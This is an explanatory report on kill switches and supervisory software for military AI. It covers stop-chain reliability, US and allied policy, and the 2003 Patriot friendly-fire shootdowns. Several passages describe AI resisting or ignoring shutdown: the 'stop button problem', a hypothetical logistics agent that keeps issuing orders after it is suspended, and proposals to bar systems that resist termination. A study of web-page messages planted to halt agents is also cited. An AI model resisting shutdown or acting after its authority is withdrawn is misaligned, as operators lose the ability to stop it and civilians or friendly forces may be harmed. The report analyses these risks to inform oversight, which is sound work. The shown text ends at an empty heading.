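# Kill switches and supervisory software for military AI: can operators reliably stop a system that goes wrong?

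## What it takes to stop a military system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, steer drones, run air defences and manage supplies. A kill switch for such a system is any means by which a person or program outside the system's own decision-making can halt it while it is running. The idea comes from industry. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) notes that emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor are part of the plant but separate from the process they stop, and it applies the same separation to AI.

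The case for a kill switch starts from the limits of testing. Defense One (2015) argued that testers can harden a machine only against risks they already know, and an enemy trying to hack, jam or deceive it will look for others. Some systems will therefore become errant in service, which means that a fault, human error, enemy action or learned behaviour will make them do something their operators did not intend. The US military wants operators to know how to "disengage or deactivate" an errant system, in the words of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a safety manual for the people who design and buy uncrewed vehicles.

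Some proposals add a supervisory layer, separate software that monitors the system and can block, replace or halt its actions without waiting for a person. The 2021 manual describes one form of it, the "deterministic checkpoint", at which a controller (a human or a program) reviews what the autonomous software plans to do next and either lets it proceed or intervenes. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they can check a system that learns. Some fighter aircraft already carry software of this general kind. A program can intervene faster than a person who may be looking at another screen. But supervisory software can also make mistakes, and if it relies on the same sensors as the system it monitors, one bad sensor can cause errors in both.

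### Four things called a kill switch

The most familiar kind of kill switch lets an operator stop a weapon or a vehicle. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on robots that people can safely interrupt, describes a "big red button" that either shuts the machine down or gives a person manual control. On an uncrewed vehicle, the button usually sends a radio command. The Department of Defense recommends keeping this "mission abort (kill) switch" separate from the AI software so that the AI cannot interfere with it.

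An abort command is harder to build for a munition in flight, because the munition is not meant to come back. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) excluded missiles, rockets and their submunitions from its definition of unmanned systems, which covered only machines designed to return or be recoverable. An abort has to disarm the warhead, destroy the munition or crash it on empty ground, and the command needs a data link. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes one such munition, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack the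 wrong thing, especially on long searches over large areas. A data link could have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities, and the Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

Software on a network may run as several processes on several machines, and a stop has to reach all of them. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the job keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The operator has stopped only the part he can see, a failure that a tank or a drone does not have in the same form.

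Some suppliers can also disable their own products remotely. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off access, and a company whose software checks a licence online can let the licence lapse. An armed force can hardly rely on this as its safeguard, because the supplier may not know what is going wrong in the field. It is also a danger to the force, because the supplier could switch off a system that is working. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes an architecture meant to keep control with the state, partly by making the model replaceable.

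### When "off" is not safe

Disengaging a system means breaking off its current action while leaving it on. An air-defence gun that disengages stops firing at the aircraft it was tracking, but its radar keeps searching. Deactivating a system means taking all of it, or its AI component, out of operation.

Deactivating a military system is often no safer than leaving it on. An aircraft that loses its flight control falls on whatever is underneath. A ship whose crew switches off its automatic defences during a missile attack is exposed to the next missile. Operators need a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system should end. This may mean locking the weapon, switching off the engine, returning to base or, in some cases, destroying the system. The Department of Defense defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode of operation and the surroundings.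 Its manual gives the example of armed weapons, which are unsafe while a vehicle is being transported but safe, "except to the enemy", while it is attacking a target.

Designers have to choose the safe state in advance, separately for each phase of a mission. The manual calls for an abort function that moves the system into a safe state rather than only halting it. If a drone flying a fixed pattern meets another aircraft, the right abort is to turn towards a different waypoint. For missions that go too far out for the vehicle to return home, planners should mark alternative recovery points where it can land or destroy itself. If communications fail for a set period, the vehicle should go to a safe state on its own. The manual also says operators should consider a system unsafe until someone has verified its state, including a vehicle that has been out of sight or out of contact.

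### The stop chain

Each of these stops depends on a sequence of steps called the stop chain. Suppose a supervised, armed ground robot starts to aim at a friendly truck. The operator must notice the gun moving and decide that it is an error, which is not obvious if the robot has been right all morning. The operator must then send the stop command, and the robot's radio must receive it and accept it as genuine. The robot must cut power to the firing circuit and brake. Finally, it must reach the safe state, with the gun locked and the vehicle still, and report this accurately.

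Noticing and deciding depend on people, and people tend to defer to machines. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, cite research on "automation bias", the habit of accepting a machine's decision even when it is wrong. Sending and receiving depend on the link. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a "stop button problem" at the carry-out step, in which an AI weapon works against a shutdown command because the command would interfere with its mission. The paper presents this as a possibility, not as something a fielded weapon has done. A separate abort circuit addresses the problem well on a vehicle, where it can cut power whatever the AI computes, but less well for software that halts only if it obeys a message. Lee and colleagues usefully separate failures of delivery, where the signal never arrives, from failures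 of compliance, where the signal arrives and the system carries on.

A chain of this kind has to meet two conditions, and the simpler one concerns time. The delays must add up to less than the time to harm:

notice + decide + transmit + act < time until harm

The time available to stop a system starts running when the system goes wrong, which may be well before anyone notices. Suppose an armed robot wrongly aims its gun at a truck. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice and 4 to decide, the radio takes half a second to send the stop command, and the robot takes 1.5 seconds to lock its weapon, for a total of 9 seconds. That is soon enough to save the truck if the robot would have fired after 12 seconds, but not if it would have fired after 6. A faster radio wouldn't help in the second case, because noticing and deciding alone take 7 seconds.

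Some weapons attack too soon after release for an operator to stop them. Work's example in the CNAS paper is the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, each of which finds and attacks a target by itself within seconds. Work calculates that a human decision on each munition would take 40 operators, and he concludes that a blanket rule requiring real-time supervision and a power to deactivate is neither realistic nor desirable. Such a rule might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. His point about the 40 operators is hard to dispute, but it rules out only a stop after the munitions are released. The dispenser first has to fly to its targets, and an operator would have more time to stop it then if it had a link to receive the command. Work himself accepts human review partway through an attack where it is feasible and valuable.

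After the "flash crash" of 2010, regulators imposed circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices plunge. A Defense One article used these as a model for "human circuit breakers" in autonomous systems. But a person supervising a missile battery lacks two advantages of a market breaker. The market breaker trips at a preset price, so nobody has to notice or decide anything, and halting trading leaves the market in a tolerable state.

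The other condition concerns probability. A stop succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones worked:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(decide) × P(send) × P(receive) × P(carry out) × P(safe state)

If each of the six steps has a 0.95 chance of working, the product is about 0.74, so roughly one stop in four fails. At 0.99 each, the product is about 0.94, and about one stop in seventeen still fails. For the whole chain to reach 0.99, each step would have to reach about 0.998. The chain can't be more reliable than its worst step, however much the other five improve.

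The two conditions are linked. An operator who makes the right call 99 times in 100 when he has a minute may be right only half the time when he has five seconds, so the figure for each step must be its chance of success in the time available. It must also reflect the circumstances in which someone would need the stop. A radio link that delivers 99 commands in 100 on a test range may deliver far fewer under jamming. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control, so the software takes over when a stop command is least likely to arrive. If jamming cuts the chance of reception to 0.4 and the other five steps stay at 0.99, the chance that the whole chain works falls to 0.38.

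A second radio helps if it fails independently of the first. If both use frequencies that the enemy is jamming, both fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats two safeguards at once. The Department of Defense gives this as the reason for putting the abort switch on a separate command pathway where necessary.

### Missed stops and false stops

A missed stop is a failure to stop a system that should have been stopped, and a false stop halts one that was working properly. The person or program monitoring the system must rely on imperfect signs of trouble and set a threshold for acting on them. A lower threshold leads to fewer missed stops but more false ones, because it catches more of the real faults and also more of the odd but harmless behaviour.

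Because most engagements go as intended, even a sensitive monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 engagements are errant, a monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly halts 5 per cent of the rest will produce about 50 false stops, so more than four in five of its alarms are wrong. A less sensitive setting might wrongly halt only 1 per cent, or about 10 engagements, but catch only 6 of the 10 errant ones. Neither setting is best for every system. A false stop of a surveillance drone wastes a flight, while a false stop of a ship's defences under attack may lead to the loss of the ship. An operator who has sat through 50 false alarms may also start to ignore the monitor. Changing the monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better sensors or more time to look can reduce both.

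Securing the stop command involves the same trade-off. An enemy who can send the command can easily disable a fleet, so the Department of Defense wants vehicles to reject commands from anyone but the authorised controller. Each check makes a forged stop less likely to work but adds a way for a genuine one to fail, such as out-of-date keys or interference that damages the message. Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in software. They planted messages in web pages to halt AI agents carrying out harmful tasks, and every message they tried also disturbed agents doing legitimate tasks.

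### Human in, on and out of the loop

The importance of the stop chain depends on the operator's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds, selects and attacks a target. Firlej and Taeihagh set out the usual terms for the operator's place.

With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a person's command. If the operator does nothing, it does not fire.

With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can override it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a similar definition. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead, so every step needed to stop it has to work in time.

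A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without human input. After launch, only limits that its makers or users set beforehand, such as a search area or a time limit, can restrain it.

US policy defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it, and the line between the two is not always clear. Firlej and Taeihagh compare a weapon that nobody can override after launch with one that an operator can override in a very short window, and ask whether a human really controls the latter. Under the time condition, the answer depends on the length of the window. If a veto takes 7 seconds to use and expires after 5, the human is out of the loop, even if the weapon is labeled "on the loop". *Preserving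 Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* makes a similar point about "human in the loop", arguing that having a person in the chain preserves human authority only if the design lets that person contest and interrupt the model's output.

Paul Scharre, who had helped write Pentagon policy on weapons that would choose their own targets, examined the danger of catastrophic accidents with such weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). According to Gizmodo's account of the report, a controller in the loop who sees a weapon begin to fail can hit the kill switch, but an autonomous weapon can do its damage before a person can intervene.

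When Scharre wrote, most of those weapons did not yet exist. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian drone maker quoted in the article, AI identified the targets and the crew only had to launch the drones. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026), drawing on The New York Times, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the area and that its onboard AI reportedly picked the object to strike. The drone could operate without components for remote piloting. If it carried no other receiver, its operators could not have called it off after launch, even if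 they had seen where it was heading.

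## How the duty to switch off errant systems entered military policy

The Pentagon had rules for stopping autonomous weapons before it had any for AI in general. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012. A directive binds the whole department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2026 Senate bill reuses much of the wording of Directive 3000.09, with small changes that affect who must be able to stop which systems.

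### The 2012 directive

The directive required a weapon to complete its attack in a time consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to end the attack or request the operator's input before continuing. The directive also required the weapon's controls to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

Under the time limit, the weapon stops itself. A timer inside a munition needs no radio link or attentive operator, so it avoids most of the stop chain. But it only limits how long an errant weapon can do harm. It would not prevent a munition with 30 minutes to search from mistaking an ambulance for a rocket launcher in the first minute.

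The rule on controls is weaker than it looks, because a clear procedure for stopping a system does not guarantee that operators can stop it. Jamming, for example, can block the stop command even if the manual clearly explains how to send it.

The directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from starting to select their own targets when communications fail. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that a person has selected. The directive had no equivalent rule for fully autonomous weapons.

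### From weapons to all military AI

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed five ethical principles for all of the department's AI, including software not used in weapons. Under the fifth principle, "governable", AI systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and should allow for "human or automated" disengagement or deactivation if they show unintended behaviour, including escalation. A system would therefore comply if it had either an operator's switch or a supervisory layer that could shut it down.

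The Pentagon adopted the principles on 24 February 2020 and shortened this one. It kept "the ability to disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, but dropped "human or automated" and the reference to escalation. The shorter wording no longer mentions supervisory software, though it doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't specify who must be able to stop the system. An operator's button would satisfy the principle, and on a literal reading a supplier's remote lockout would too.

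NATO's 2021 principle of "governability" is looser than the Pentagon's, which requires the ability to switch a system off. NATO's calls for the ability to take steps, "such as" disengaging or deactivating a system, when it shows unintended behaviour. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, likewise gives disengagement as an example of how to respond. Neither international text is legally binding or provides for inspections.

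States have held talks on a binding agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Like the directive's time limit, these limits are set before launch and do not depend on anyone reacting in time. The group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a stronger text.

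### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and noted that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. The revision added a geographic limit to the existing time limit in the rule on ending attacks, and it kept the procedures for deactivation.

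The main check on these rules is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This matters because a software update could slow or disable the weapon's stop function. The Arms Control Association, however, said the directive's revision appeared intended to make deployment easier by clarifying the review process.

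Some weapons are exempt from the review. One exemption covers systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. A second exemption covers supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and ships. Supervision helps to justify both exemptions, but senior officials would use the review to ask whether the supervisor could stop the weapon in time. It is doubtful that a supervisor could do so when the weapon reacts to an incoming missile in seconds.

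The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws, covers notifying Congress of these waivers. Notification lets Congress object but doesn't require anyone to test whether the system can be stopped.

The directive also leaves out cyber systems. Horowitz said that other policies governed them and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An AI agent that attacks computer networks therefore falls under the short "governable" principle but not the directive's more detailed rules.

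Targeting software raises a similar problem. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the duty to stop covers only the drone, an operator could recall one drone while the software sends the same wrong target to the next.

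### Pressure to deploy faster

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Worthy News' *Hegseth Unveils Pentagon AI Acceleration Push at SpaceX* reported that a new "barrier removal SWAT team" could waive requirements and that the department would treat delays in testing as operational risks.

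The military also revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". This shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop makes the ability to stop a system far more important, because an attack would go ahead unless someone intervened.

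A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In its statement to NOTUS, the department attributed a similar assurance to Directive 3000.09. But the directive sets a looser standard, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It allows autonomous weapons and sets out how to get them approved.

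On 5 June, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and therefore whether the 2023 rules on ending attacks and deactivating weapons still stand. The memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted that phrase when the Arizona Democrat wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians.

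The phrase does not identify the off switch as a barrier, and generals who want more drones have no obvious reason to want drones they can't recall. Reviews and tests are more likely targets because they take time, but without them nobody knows whether the switch works.

Meanwhile, plans to use more autonomous weapons have gone ahead. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to set up a single command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The next day the Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

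### What members of Congress proposed

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026) reported that it would forbid the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. This rule covers the start of an attack, and it would reduce the need for an emergency stop, since a weapon that waits for permission does nothing if the operator is absent. But an operator who authorises an attack and then sees a school bus drive into view would still need a way to stop the weapon.

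Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. The bill would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, and it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets. Trained operators would need clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". They would also need real-time or near-real-time feedback on the state of the system and the quality of its data, which would help them notice when something was wrong.

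When a weapon cannot keep within its limits, the directive lets it either end the attack or get the operator's input and carry on. The HALO Act would make it stop attacking until an operator and a commander had completed an evaluation, including an assessment of deficiencies and recommended changes. That is sensible for a drone hunting vehicles over a town, but it could prolong a mistaken stop by a ship's guns during a missile attack. The bill exempts most supervised ship defences from its senior review, but not from this rule.

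The bill would also extend the lost-link rule to fully autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. After losing contact, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. But the clause refers to "general classes or specific types of targets" as well as individual ones, so an operator who had selected "tanks" before launch could argue that the drone was free to find and attack any tank after the link failed. Schiff would need to tighten the wording to prevent that.

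The HALO Act requires detailed checks, including senior reviews, realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and quarterly cyber tests. But one of the most relevant tests is optional: testing "may include" how operators respond, to make sure they have enough time to exercise judgment and reject the system's recommendations. A weapon could pass every mandatory test without anyone measuring how long an operator takes to stop it.

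Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat in the House of Representatives, addressed general AI models in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Her text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would make the Pentagon review gaps in "human override mechanisms" and "agent termination controls". It would also bar spending on any advanced AI system that the defence secretary determined to be an unacceptable risk to human control, including one that had shown it could resist shutdown or prevent "reliable termination".

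Within a year of the law taking effect, the secretary would have to set criteria, a standard of evidence and a testing protocol for these decisions. The secretary would also have to reassess each decision at least every two years. A separate clause would bar systems that show the capability to resist shutdown without human authorisation, whether or not the resistance succeeds. A model that tried to block its own shutdown in a laboratory could therefore become ineligible, even if the operators switched it off without difficulty.

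Foushee's amendment defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²³ operations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-3 passed in 2020, or systems that meet performance thresholds set by the secretary. Large language models easily meet this definition, but a small image-recognition program on a drone may not. The amendment would not change Directive 3000.09, so whether such a drone must have a stop function would still depend on the directive.

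Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, offered another *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would bar autonomous weapons from using AI for offensive lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The secretary could waive the ban if a threat were imminent, but would have to notify Congress within five days. The amendment does not require a way to stop the weapons.

Two further proposals concern reporting. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, want large AI contractors to report past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions" to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies would have seven days to disclose worrying conduct after finding it material. The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July included a programme for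 reporting AI failures inside the department (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such reports could reveal a pattern of failed stops, but they would arrive too late to stop the system that prompted them.

In early October, the House and Senate had not yet agreed on the final defence bill for fiscal year 2027. On 30 November, the heads of Project Agincourt were still preparing in case Congress did not give the new command its powers, according to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

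The broadest demand came from Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, who said in a Fox News interview in September that every AI system built into current US defences should have safeguards allowing an immediate shutdown if necessary. Russian outlets circulated her words abroad in translation, including Sputnik in *美国会议员呼吁五角大楼确保可以禁用人工智能的能力* (2026). Unlike most of the formal texts, she specified how quickly a system should stop. But immediate shutdown is a poor standard unless it also defines a safe state for the system to enter, especially for missile defence.

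| Text | Who can stop what | Speed of the stop | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board (2019) | A person or a program; any deployed AI showing unintended behaviour | Not set | None in the principle |
| "Governable" principle (2020) | Nobody named; the same systems | Not set | None in the principle |
| NATO (2021) and Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody named; switching off is one possible response | Not set | Left to each state |
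| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The weapon ends its own attack; operators deactivate functions | Limits the length of an attack, not the delay in stopping it | Senior review, with exemptions and waivers |
| HALO Act (proposed) | The weapon ends its own attack; operators disable all functions | As in the directive | Senior review and tests; timing of operators optional |
| Foushee amendment (proposed) | Nobody named; advanced AI must not resist shutdown | Not set | Testing protocol for the secretary to write |
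| Luna's call | Nobody named; all AI in current defences | Immediate | None |

None of these texts specifies how often a shutdown must work. A system could have clear procedures for deactivation and still fail to stop one time in four. Foushee's amendment comes closest to a standard, because it refers to reliable termination and would require the secretary to write a test for it.

### Whether the duty belongs in law

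The events of 2026 give supporters of legislation a good argument. A president ordered a rewrite of the main safeguard in 90 days, with the stated aim of faster deployment, and did not need a vote. A statute would be harder to change. In his letter, Gallego adds the military argument that the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights abroad if autonomous weapons kill allied soldiers or civilians. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI without sensible guardrails.

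Officials answer that delay is dangerous too. The April doctrine argues that the speed of future warfare and the progress of rival powers may require fully autonomous systems. If an enemy's drones attack faster than people can respond, a rule that makes every weapon wait for a supervisor could lead to deaths. This is a serious objection to requiring human approval or constant supervision in all cases, but a much weaker one to testing whether operators can stop a system, because the testing happens before the battle.

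A law would not help much, though, if it only made the directive's vague phrases permanent, because "clear procedures" would be as hard to enforce in a statute as in a directive. Schiff could improve his bill considerably by making the test of operators' response times mandatory and by requiring developers to report how often the stop fails, including under jamming.

Many campaigners think that even a reliable off switch would fall short of human control, because a commander must also understand what a weapon will attack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty that would ban weapons that target people and would require meaningful human control over the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asks for "timely intervention and deactivation", but also for limits on targets, duration and area, and for a ban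 on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough.

The Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia supports the case for geographic limits. A working link might have let the operators call the drone off, if they had been watching and had recognised the mistake in time. A limit on target types might also have failed, because the same software that picked the petrol station would have had to identify it as non-military. To keep the drone out of the city, the software would have needed only the drone's location.

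## Air-defence weapons that fired before anyone stopped them

For decades, armed forces have used air defences that can fire by themselves, because missiles and aircraft can arrive too fast for people to handle one by one. In two of the best-documented failures, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The operators could have held fire in both cases.

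A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks an object, and software classifies it from how it flies and other clues. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Army air defences for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

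Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has described it as automated with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". In automatic mode, though, the human is only "on the loop", meaning that an operator can intervene but the system doesn't need approval to fire.

The Army took the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in time. Hawley says the Army came out of the war trusting it too much. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, and a specialist on the Army's later investigation told him he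 had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members were killed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen then indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly towards them.

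The software's criteria for this type of missile covered many models from around the world. They were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew could check an aircraft's identity with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal that the aircraft answers automatically if its equipment works. The Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also could not check for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes.

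The crew's check was less independent of the software than it looked, because both treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. One failed transponder therefore caused both the software and the crew to make the same mistake, a common-cause failure that repeating the check would not have prevented.

A wider view of the airspace might have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working by itself, whatever mode its software was in.

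The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Most of the stop chain hardly mattered because they were sitting at the controls and could hold fire without a radio link. They did not notice that the system had misclassified the aircraft. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

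Waiting was risky at the time, because the crew might have died if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules. The rules therefore allowed the error, which is a worse problem than one careless crew.

### The Navy F/A-18

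After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. A launcher on standby could not fire, so the precaution served as an improvised kill switch. The second accident happened on 2 April, while this precaution was in force.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the launchers to prepare, but the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready also gave it permission to fire. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker then found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

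Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If so, better identification of aircraft might have saved White. But in Hawley's account, the operators were looking at a false track and never at White's aircraft, so no IFF check on that track could have produced a friendly reply.

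The crew that shot down the Tornado deliberately fired at something they believed was attacking them, but the tactical director in the second shootdown did not know that his order would fire anything. The precaution prevented firing only by keeping the launchers unready, so preparing them removed the only barrier.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. White's father said the interceptors destroyed the aircraft less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of a news report on the investigation. In that time the director would have had to realise that the launchers had fired, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort order to the right crew. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias, and he seems right. The news report also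 says soldiers had broken the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status, although the published summary did not explain how.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units, two of them against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because it includes one in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. The Patriot did not fire in that incident, so Hawley's count better measures how often Patriot crews failed to stop a wrong shot.

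Two of Patriot's 11 shots were wrong, or 18 per cent, but that was only about one shootdown for every 20,000 coalition sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the shots. A crew who knew this ratio would have had good reason to doubt an alarm near a coalition air base, but their training encouraged them to trust it.

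### The Oerlikon gun

In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun of the South African army killed nine soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. When a gun starts firing in the wrong direction, its crew does not have even the moment between alarm and launch that a missile battery's crew has.

The cause is not fully clear. Early press reports suggested a possible fault in the computer control, while the military's inquiry attributed the accident to a mechanical failure. If the inquiry was right, the accident is weak evidence about software that chooses the wrong target, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite it as an example of that problem.

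It does show how little a person can do once such a gun is firing. The twin 35 mm barrels together fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, or 18 a second. Someone waiting for a signal with a finger on a button takes about a quarter of a second to press it, in which time the gun could fire four or five rounds. Someone who is surprised and has to work out what is happening could easily take two seconds, long enough for 36 rounds if the burst lasts that long.

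An emergency stop could shorten a long burst, but it could not prevent the first rounds. Protecting people from those rounds requires measures taken before the shooting starts, such as a mechanical block that keeps the barrels from swinging towards them, or a rule that keeps everyone out of the area the gun could fire into.

### Why operators do not step in

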